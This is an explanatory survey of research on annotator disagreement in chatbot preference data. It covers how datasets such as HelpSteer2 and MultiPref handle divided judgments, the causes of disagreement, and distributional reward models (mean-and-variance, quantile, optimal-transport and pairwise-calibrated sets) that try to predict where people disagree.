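To test distributional preference learning on people who disagree, researchers needed several people's judgments of the same two chatbot responses. The creators of two 2024 datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, had collected such judgments but at first published only merged labels. With their help, Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the separate judgments in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), studied why the annotators disagreed, and trained reward models to predict where annotators would disagree.

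### How HelpSteer2 lost its disagreements

NVIDIA built the HelpSteer2 dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) to train reward models. About 1,000 US annotators rated responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points.

Wang and colleagues collected the extra ratings to improve agreement. They thought that noisy ratings would make it harder for a reward model to learn what deserves a high score, so they kept only the three ratings closest to one another. Their contractor removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. Wang and colleagues also dropped the roughly 10% of samples where the remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Altogether, these steps excluded about half of the ratings from the published dataset.

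Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection, as the team clarified its guidelines and selected ratings, and to 0.791 after the last filter. This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings four points apart count 16 times as much as ratings one point apart. Deleting the largest disagreements therefore raises kappa whether or not they were mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some of these disagreements came from individual preferences.

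A reward model trained on the dataset led the leaderboard of RewardBench, the usual benchmark, in June 2024 with 92.0% accuracy. But every RewardBench task has one response marked as better, so the benchmark can't measure what a reward model loses when its training data leaves out minority opinions. NVIDIA used a similar filter for a later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reasoning that large disagreements suggest an overly subjective task or annotators who missed something important.

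### Which pairs count as divided

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses, each judged by two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) defines as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Each annotator either called a tie or chose the better response and said whether it was significantly or slightly better.

Zhang and colleagues call a pair of responses diverging if the annotators disagree about which is better and at least one of them has a significant preference. A pair counts if one person finds response A significantly better and another finds B slightly better, but not if both preferences are slight. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately, so for that dataset Zhang and colleagues treat a one-point difference as a slight preference and a difference of two or more points as a significant one.

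By this rule, 39% of MultiPref's pairs are diverging, as are 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000 pairs when the judgments NVIDIA had filtered out are included. The weighted kappa for preferences is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

These numbers alone don't show that people want different things. If every pair had a better response and each annotator independently picked it 88% of the time, four annotators would be divided on about 40% of pairs, ignoring ties. Three annotators, as HelpSteer2 usually had, would be divided on 32%, so part of the difference between the datasets may come from the number of annotators per pair.

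Hiring expert annotators gives a developer somewhat different labels but doesn't remove the disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a reanalysis of MultiPref, found that the two experts on a pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

### Ten causes

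To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the category percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt allows several interpretations | 20 | 22 |
| Length and detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
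| Taste in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Technical complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16 | 0 |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4 | 4 |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5 | 4 |
| Both refuse in different ways | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in the responses | 14 | 24 |

For the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described what a PostgreSQL server does, while the other acted as the server and displayed a command prompt. For a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Annotators disagreed about safety refusals in MultiPref but not in HelpSteer2, partly because some of MultiPref's prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

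Three of the researchers then independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, their kappas were 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. On a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets, their agreement was 0.68 and 0.62. So the categories are usable, though the researchers often disagreed about which ones applied.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, with factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influencing over 75% of them. Their lists of causes make this plausible, but they inferred those causes from the responses. Their error category covers mistakes in a response that some annotators missed or minded less than others, but no category covers annotators who weren't paying attention. If an inattentive annotator picked at random between a long and a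 short answer, the researchers would probably attribute the disagreement to length.

*RE-PO* (2025) takes the opposite approach to the same data. It estimates how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators is, much as Dawid and Skene did, and uses the estimates in training. The method improved results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges the responses. Weighting annotators by reliability can therefore help, but a judge that picks one winner is a poor test of whether the down-weighted annotators were careless or had different tastes.

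### Confident scores for divided pairs

A reward model that reflected divided opinion would give the two responses in a diverging pair similar scores. To test whether ordinary reward models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models based on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model, once on majority labels and once on each annotator's individual label. The table shows the average probability that each reward model gave to the response it scored higher, so 0.5 would mean equal scores in every pair.

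| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreed winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the reward models were about as confident when annotators were divided as when they agreed, and slightly more confident when both sides felt strongly. On HelpSteer2, they were slightly less confident on diverging pairs than on agreed ones. A chatbot trained on such scores receives nearly as much reward for siding with one group of annotators as for writing an answer that everyone prefers.

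Training on every label lowered the reward models' confidence, but by a similar amount for pairs on which annotators agreed and pairs on which they diverged. It should have lowered confidence more for the diverging pairs, because the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair that splits annotators two to two is smallest when the scores are equal. The models seem to have learned that people disagree fairly often, but not how to predict which pairs they will disagree on, at least for pairs outside the training data.

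### A mean and a variance for each response

Zhang and colleagues' alternative starts from the same idea as the normal version of distributional preference learning: each response gets a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. They made two changes. The first is to drop the assumption that the rewards of the two responses are independent. The difference between the rewards then has the distribution

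$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, as in Thurstone's law. Zhang and colleagues set $\rho$ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 that they tuned. This is a rough substitute for measuring how each person's opinions of the two responses go together. They use $\rho$ only in training, since nobody knows the share of ties for a new pair.

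They also use all the answers an annotator could give, whereas the 2023 loss skips ties and treats slight and significant preferences alike. They count a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and 1.5 or more as a significant one. The same cutoffs with a minus sign apply to B.

Suppose A's mean is 1 point higher than B's, both standard deviations are 1, and there is no correlation. The difference then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+1}$, or about 1.41. The chance of a significant preference for A is the chance that the difference is at least 1.5:

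$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.5 - 1}{1.41}\right) \approx 0.36$$

The other probabilities follow in the same way. The last column shows what happens if both standard deviations are only 0.3:

| Annotator's answer | Standard deviations of 1 (%) | Standard deviations of 0.3 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A significantly better | 36.2 | 11.9 |
| A slightly better | 27.6 | 76.1 |
| Tie | 21.7 | 11.9 |
| B slightly better | 10.6 | 0.0 |
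| B significantly better | 3.9 | 0.0 |

Both columns have the same mean gap, but only the wide distributions allow for a substantial share of people who prefer B. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard deviation of the difference from 1.41 to 1 and make answers for B less likely.

Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between these probabilities and the annotators' answers, so all four votes on a pair count together, as in soft-label training. Zhang and colleagues add 0.05 to each probability and rescale, which prevents one surprising vote from producing a very large loss. If two annotators find A significantly better, one finds it slightly better and one finds B slightly better, the loss is 0.37 for the wide distributions and 0.87 for the narrow ones, so training would widen the narrow ones.

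A simpler reward model trained for HelpSteer2 predicts the share of annotators who will give a response each score from 1 to 5. This five-way classifier does not rely on a bell curve, but it requires individual ratings, which most preference datasets lack.

### Finding the pairs that divide people

Zhang and colleagues flag a pair as diverging under the mean-and-variance model when the gap between the means is small compared with the standard deviations. For the five-way classifier, they multiply the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5, which gives a high value when some annotators are likely to strongly dislike a response and others to strongly like it. With single-score models, they have only the gap between the scores, so they treat a small gap as a sign of disagreement.

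They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair from the rest. Random guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy is how often the response a reward model scores higher matches an annotator's choice.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
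| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.638 | 0.400 | – | – |
| 2023 distributional method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model detected disagreement better than the single-score models without losing accuracy. The 2023 experiment had lacked this evidence. But an AUROC of 0.615 is low. Given one diverging pair and one non-diverging pair, the model would rank them correctly about three times in five.

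Its advantage over the 2023 method is harder to interpret. On HelpSteer2 the AUROC improved by only 0.009, and the larger gain on MultiPref could come from the correlation, the ties or the distinction between slight and significant preferences. The 2023 method's accuracy of 53% is also surprisingly poor, since it was about as accurate as a single-score model in Siththaranjan and colleagues' own experiment.

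The single scores carried some information about disagreement. An AUROC below 0.5 means that diverging pairs tended to have larger reward gaps, not smaller ones. Reversing Nemotron's ranking would give an AUROC of 0.600, close to the mean-and-variance model's 0.615. Perhaps the features that produce large gaps, such as big differences in length or format, are also the ones that people disagree about. But a developer would need data from several annotators to discover that the ranking should be reversed.

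The five-way classifier's better result suggests that the kind of data matters at least as much as the reward model. A score from 1 to 5 records how much someone likes a response, while a comparison records only which response they prefer.

### AI judges pick a winner

An AI judge could call a tie when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues found that on MultiPref, the judge they tested named a winner for 73.8% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed on a winner. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

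Its choices also favored certain policies. When one response complied with a contested request and the other refused, compliance won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Among refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of their comparisons, while those that plainly stated an inability to comply won 22%. For unclear prompts, answers covering several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while requests for clarification averaged 6.94. A chatbot designed to ask for clarification when it is unsure would therefore score lower, even though that policy is reasonable.

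Zhang and colleagues used their five-way classifier to rank prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by how divisive they were, and read the top 50. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time. They recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This makes sense for comparing overall ability, but researchers still need to test how chatbots handle contested requests.

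*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way researchers choose disputed items can make an AI judge seem to match the merged human label better than a person does. Suppose three people score a response 1, 3 and 5, and the item counts as disputed only because these scores are far apart. A judge that always answers 3, without reading the response, matches their median exactly. If each person is instead compared with the median of the other two, the errors are 3, 0 and 3, so the people look much worse than the judge.

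He and colleagues tested this on ratings of code summaries, commit messages (notes that describe changes to code) and code readability. On disputed code summaries, a person placed in the judge's role showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4 Turbo. With a fair human baseline, the best judges from the original studies did worse than people overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

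Jha compared three open-weight judges with MultiPref's two groups, crowdworkers and experts. All three agreed more with the crowdworkers, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Switching between the groups did not change the ranking of the six chatbots in the dataset, but Jha estimates that a change of the same size would reorder a ranking of ten models 86% of the time.

### Synthetic second opinions

Collecting more human judgments is expensive, so Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a language model supply them. For each pair in four existing datasets, they sampled ten judgments from Llama 3, in its 70-billion-parameter version. They turned the votes into a margin:

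$$m = \frac{|k - 5|}{5}$$

where $k$ is the number of votes for one of the responses. A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, 9–1 gives 0.8, and 5–5 gives 0. The loss is then

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the response that the human annotator chose and $r_l$ is the score of the other. If the chosen response is 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31 with a margin of 0 and 0.69 with a margin of 1. The reward model therefore has more reason to widen the gap when the synthetic votes agree. It still gives each response a single score.

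To test this, three annotators looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On the 106 pairs whose prompts have several good answers, the margin raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 with a single correct answer, the correlation stayed at about 0.80. The largest gain was on 25 pairs from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, where the correlation rose from 0.472 to 0.658. It fell slightly on two of the other five datasets.

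With so few pairs, these differences are uncertain, and three people's guesses about a crowd are no substitute for polling one. The formula also ignores the direction of the synthetic vote, so ten votes against the human annotator's choice produce the same margin as ten votes for it. The reward model then becomes more confident in a label that every synthetic annotator rejected.

Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on whether language models can represent varied human preferences. Ni and colleagues later got discouraging results on HelpSteer2.

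### Whose ratings, and how to combine them

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement in the data changes the chatbot trained on it. The 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People who rated the same response gave it different scores 85.3% of the time.

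They then trained seven language models on ratings from different groups, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic responses than those trained on men's, scoring 0.035 lower on toxicity. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than in those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher in models trained on White participants' ratings than in those trained on Black participants'.

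These effects were small but appeared across models. However, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, did the scoring. Black and conservative participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did, so the groups may define emotional awareness differently. A higher score may partly mean that the responses better fit the standard GPT-4o mini applied. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but this doesn't show whether they agreed equally with every group's ratings.

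The way of combining ratings had a larger effect. Each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---:|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that keeping disagreement makes models safer, since training on every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than training on the majority vote. But averaging the ratings did about as well, even though it hides disagreement. A response rated 1 and 5 gets a 3, just like one rated 3 by both people. The result is therefore better evidence for using everyone's ratings than for keeping them separate. The amount of data may also have contributed, since requiring unanimity leaves out most of the responses.

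### When the question creates the disagreement

People who choose different responses may still find each other's choices acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. When someone asks about Malaysia's independence, for example, both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, are defensible dates. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the three responses were acceptable to a majority of the three people who judged them.

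That number mainly reflects how readily people accepted responses. They accepted 65% overall, and random acceptance at that rate would have led about 80% of prompts to meet the same condition, so the study doesn't show that groups with distinct outlooks supported different answers. It also shows that a forced choice can divide the vote among people who would be happy with either response.

A more serious objection is that some annotators have no preference to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research that began with the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, Converse reported that many people gave essentially random answers when surveyors repeated a political question months later. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot, so changing the wording or order can change their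 answers. If annotators judge chatbots this way, a distributional reward model would represent random answers as diverse values.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, 20% of these repeated ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness, 36% did. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms annotator rated one request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls as 100 and a reworded version as 0.

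Researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given different ratings to identical responses, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement problems and one as a real but unsettled preference. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because they had selected cases with large inconsistencies. On prompts in PluriHarms that differed only in wording, 71% of the repeated ratings were within 15 points. Scores can also change when preferences don't, since someone can use a scale more generously one day and still rank the responses in the same order.

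Less consistent annotators, however, rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a reason to check annotators' consistency before combining their ratings. But a consistency test may favor strict annotators and remove permissive ones whose ratings reflect their real views, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve reward models.

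Their objection doesn't undermine all of Zhang and colleagues' findings. A person who chooses response A three times out of four has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible. They also accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their argument is strongest for contested questions about values, where distributional reward models are supposed to be most useful. If a response's scores are widely spread, a developer needs to know whether people hold opposing views or whether the same people would answer differently tomorrow.

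Asking some annotators to judge the same pair again would help, but widely used preference datasets rarely include such repeats. Repeats would also miss a problem that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency test, and their disagreement would look like a conflict of values even though they had answered different questions. In that case, the developer should rewrite the instructions before training a reward model to predict the disagreement.

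## Competing ways to represent a reward distribution, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 version of distributional preference learning used comparisons to learn either a bell curve for each response or probabilities for ten possible scores. Researchers have since tried categories, percentiles, random samples and sets of reward functions. These designs can represent different shapes of opinion. They also learn from different data, which affects what their spread means. For example, training data with one merged rating per response contains no record of two people disagreeing about the same answer.

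### Six categories and an unequal penalty

In *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted opinions into six categories and gave each category a reward. Their distributional preference reward model (DPRM) predicts the share of annotators who would put a response in each category.

| Category | Reward |
|---|---:|
| Helpful, harmless | 1 |
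| Neutral, harmless | 0.5 |
| Not helpful, harmless | −1 |
| Helpful, harmful | −1 |
| Neutral, harmful | −1.5 |
| Not helpful, harmful | −3 |

Suppose 90% of annotators choose the first category and 10% the second. One model wrongly assigns the 10% to "not helpful, harmless", and another assigns it to "not helpful, harmful". The second mistake is worse, but cross-entropy, the usual soft-label loss, is the same for both. It depends only on the probabilities of the categories that annotators chose, and both models give those categories the same probabilities.

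Li and colleagues therefore used optimal transport, which multiplies each bit of misplaced probability by the distance it has to move. The distance between two categories is the difference between their rewards:

$$0.1 \times |0.5 - (-1)| = 0.15 \qquad\qquad 0.1 \times |0.5 - (-3)| = 0.35$$

This is the Wasserstein distance that the 2025 shared task on disagreement used for ratings, except that the steps between categories are unequal and depend entirely on the reward table. "Not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a reward of −1, so the distance between them is zero. The loss would therefore not change if a model confused a useless answer with competent instructions for something dangerous.

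Li and colleagues had no judgments from a real crowd to learn from, so they mostly simulated the annotators. They took 12,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data and used a commercial language model to estimate how a varied population would judge each response. They then had the model play different personas and added the personas' votes to the estimate. Human judges evaluated the finished chatbots.

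In that evaluation, judges picked the best of five responses to unfamiliar prompts. Chatbots trained with the optimal-transport version won 29.7% of the time, compared with 17.0% for an ordinary reward model and 13.6% for the chatbot before reinforcement learning. Chatbots trained with the same six categories but a cross-entropy loss won 17.8% of the time. The loss seems to have mattered more than the categories, although one human test isn't enough to establish that.

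### Nineteen percentiles

Dorka's quantile reward model (2024) needs no fixed categories. It predicts 19 percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, for each of 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Ordinary regression penalizes an error equally in both directions. For percentile $\tau$, quantile regression instead uses

$$L = \begin{cases} \tau\,|y - q| & \text{if the real score } y \text{ is at or above the prediction } q \\ (1-\tau)\,|y - q| & \text{if it is below} \end{cases}$$

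At the 90th percentile, predicting 0.1 too low adds 0.09 to the loss, and predicting 0.1 too high adds 0.01. Training therefore raises the prediction until only about a tenth of the scores lie above it. If half of the scores for some kind of answer are 0.2 and half are 0.9, ordinary regression predicts 0.55, while quantile regression predicts 0.2 for the percentiles below the 50th and 0.9 for those above it.

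A second network then weights the 19 qualities according to the prompt, and the model adds their percentiles using those weights. This step can show disagreement about the overall score when annotators' totals are the same. Suppose half the annotators rate an answer 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while the other half do the reverse. With equal weights, every annotator's total is 0.5. But the 25th percentile is 0 for both qualities and the 75th is 1 for both, so the combined distribution has half its probability at 0 and half at 1. Adding percentiles is correct only if the people who rate an answer low on one quality also rate it low on the others.

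Dorka left training on several annotators' conflicting labels for the same response to future work. Instead, the model learns the spread of its predicted rewards from responses that it represents similarly but that received different scores. Some of those score differences may reflect taste, and others may reflect differences in quality that the model's inputs do not capture.

On RewardBench, the quantile model scored 91.2, and ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per quality, scored 90.8. Dorka suspects that the quantile model handles conflicting annotations better, but the 0.4-point difference is small, and ArmoRM scored higher on the safety questions.

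To train a chatbot to avoid answers that some people would hate, Dorka replaced the average reward with the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$, which falls more and more steeply as the reward $r$ decreases. With $\lambda = 2$, an answer that everyone scores 0.5 gets −0.37. An answer that half the people score 0 and half score 1 has the same average reward but gets −0.57. A chatbot trained this way had higher rewards at the 5th to 25th percentiles than one trained on the average, and about the same average reward. However, the quantile model that supplied the training rewards also scored the answers, so the result shows that the training worked as designed but doesn't establish that people found fewer answers terrible.

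### Disagreement mixed with missing knowledge

In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou and colleagues used a bell curve for each quality to capture variation in preferences, and the gaps between three models with different random starts to detect missing knowledge. They tried two ways of learning the bell curve. Maximum likelihood adjusts the mean and standard deviation to make the training scores as probable as possible. The other method, sampled regression, draws a random score from the curve and penalizes its squared distance from the training score $R$. On average, that penalty is

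$$(\mu - R)^2 + \sigma^2$$

which is smallest when the standard deviation $\sigma$ is zero. Sampled regression therefore pushes the model toward a single score. It also got the best results on RewardBench:

| Version | Built on Skywork's reward model | Built on FsfairX |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting reward model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| One score per quality | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Bell curve, sampled regression | 92.9 | 89.9 |
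| Bell curve, maximum likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |

The version that learns a real spread did slightly worse than the one with no spread. Lou and colleagues attribute the success of sampled regression to its random noise, which may make the model more robust. They used maximum likelihood for their tests of uncertainty and expect it to do better on messier data. They had trained on HelpSteer2, from which NVIDIA had removed the largest disagreements before publication, so little variation in preferences was left to learn.

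The test for missing knowledge used arithmetic problems, which language models of this kind handled badly. The three models' scores diverged more than on familiar data, as they should. But each model's bell curve also became much wider, even though the answer to a sum is not a matter of taste. A wide curve can therefore mean either that people disagree about an answer or that the answer is unfamiliar to the model.

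For some purposes this confusion is harmless. Lou and colleagues trained a chatbot with a penalty on responses whose uncertainty was above a threshold. Without the penalty, the chatbot beat its starting version in 60.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Its win rate was higher with the penalty, at all three thresholds they tried. But the same penalty would steer a chatbot away from answers that divide people, even when the reward model accurately predicts that division.

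*RewardUQ* measures only missing knowledge and avoids the ambiguity by assuming that each response has one true reward. If one response's reward lies between 1 and 2 and another's between 0 and 1, the gap is between 0 and 2. The Bradley-Terry formula then puts the first response's chance of winning between 50% and 88%. This range reflects only uncertainty about the true rewards, so it cannot represent a split between two groups of annotators.

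### A set of reward functions that splits as the annotators do

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) learn a small set of ordinary reward functions, each with a weight, instead of describing each response by one distribution. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

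Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 50% prefer A to C. Three functions can match all of these:

| Ranking | Weight (%) | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| B, C, A | 30 | no | yes | no |
| C, A, B | 20 | yes | no | no |
| Total weight for "yes" (%) | | 70 | 80 | 50 |

A single set of Bradley-Terry scores can't do this. If it matches the first two shares, it implies that A beats C about 90% of the time.

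In practice no set matches perfectly, so the definition allows some error. A set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p} - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $p^*$ is the annotators' share for a pair, $\hat{p}$ is the set's share, and the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 means a typical error of about ten percentage points.

The method needs vote shares but not annotators' identities. Without them, it can't recover real groups of people, since many different populations produce the same shares. The 30% function above doesn't necessarily correspond to 30% of the annotators. It represents one coherent point of view that helps explain the votes.

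Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. Random sampling shows why. Pick $k$ annotators at random and suppose each one's preferences could be written as a reward function. For a pair that splits the population $p$ to $1-p$, the expected squared error of the sample is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

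so 25 functions are enough for an average error of 0.01. If a random sample achieves this on average, at least one set must achieve it. The proof does not say how to find that set, and they also prove that finding a perfect one is computationally hard, even with a single prompt and exact vote shares, unless P = NP.

A second theorem allows a developer to remove functions that disagree with people far more than the best available function does, with a limited loss of calibration. The guarantee is weak on contested data. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of annotators side with the majority, so even the best function disagrees with a random annotator about 37% of the time. To guarantee that outliers have at most a quarter of the weight, the theorem must define an outlier as a function that disagrees at least five times as often as the best one. No function could meet that definition here, because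 it would have to disagree 185% of the time.

To build a set, Halpern and colleagues train one reward model on the vote shares, then a second on the errors that remain, and so on, adjusting all the weights after each step. They trained eight reward models on each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, one from OpenAI's summarization project, and PersonalLLM, whose ten "annotators" were themselves reward models. Two to four models were enough to beat a theoretical limit for a single model, and the gains tapered off at about six. The models also ranked new responses differently, so they were not copies of one another.

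That theoretical limit is easy to beat, however, because it treats a single reward function as predicting 100% for one response in each pair, which is off by at least 40 points on a 60/40 split. An ordinary reward model trained on vote shares can predict 60% through a small score gap, and the experiment doesn't show that the set would predict the annotators' split better than such a model. Halpern and colleagues count only the ordering of the scores because a chatbot trained against a reward function will mostly favor the higher-scoring response, here the 60% side, whether the gap is small or large.

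Having few annotators also raises the measured error. If a population is evenly split and only four people vote, chance adds 0.0625 to the measured squared error of even a perfect set. This extra error is the same for every set tested on the same data, so it doesn't affect which set scores best.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Bell-curve reward models trained on comparisons have a problem that more data of the same kind can't fix. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set it out in May 2026, though Evan Frick had noted it briefly in a 2025 thesis. The predicted chance that one response beats another depends on the gap between their means divided by their combined standard deviation. Let the means be 2 and 1 and both standard deviations 1. Doubling everything gives

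$$\Phi\left(\frac{2-1}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{4-2}{\sqrt{2^2+2^2}}\right) \approx 0.76$$

so the comparisons fit both versions equally well. Adding a constant to every mean changes nothing either, but that was already true of ordinary Bradley-Terry scores.

The doubling is harmless when choosing among answers to one prompt, because every mean and percentile doubles and the ranking stays the same. It matters more across prompts. Annotators only compare responses that share a prompt, so a model could double the numbers for questions about religion and leave those for cooking alone without changing its predictions. Only the model's tendency to treat similar inputs alike discourages this. A developer who wants a list of the most divisive prompts, or who sets one cutoff for "too much disagreement", needs some way to fix the scale.

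Fang and colleagues fix it with two anchors, which are thresholds on the reward scale. Each training response gets two labels, saying whether it clears the lower threshold $\tau_1$ and the higher threshold $\tau_2$. This amounts to calling the response bad, normal or good. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the numbers for which $\Phi(z_1)$ and $\Phi(z_2)$ equal the probabilities of clearing the two thresholds. The standard deviation $s$ and mean $r$ are then

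$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2} \qquad\qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response clears the lower one 97.7% of the time and the higher one 84.1% of the time, then $z_1$ is 2 and $z_2$ is 1, which gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Doubling both, to a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, would leave the first rate at 97.7% but raise the second to 93.3%, so the second label rules out the doubled version.

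In simulations with known answers, two anchors let the model recover both the means and the standard deviations. The results on real data are harder to interpret. The table shows the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter reward models. PPE-P is a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot responses.

| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref: RewardBench (%) | Trained on MultiPref: PPE-P (%) | Trained on HelpSteer2: RewardBench (%) | Trained on HelpSteer2: PPE-P (%) |
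|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 72.6 | 60.4 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
| Bell curve, no anchors | 78.3 | 60.9 | 88.2 | 60.4 |
| Anchors from Skywork's reward model | 82.9 | 61.3 | 88.0 | 61.5 |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 60.5 | 88.8 | 61.8 |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1 | 61.0 | 87.6 | 61.3 |

With MultiPref, anchors added 2.4 to 4.8 points on RewardBench over the plain bell-curve model. On people's actual preferences, they added at most 0.4 points with MultiPref and 1.4 with HelpSteer2. Some of the larger gains may come from copying a stronger judge, since the Skywork model that supplied labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench. Copying can't explain all of the gains, because both models trained with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's labels scored higher than that judge's own 81.7%.

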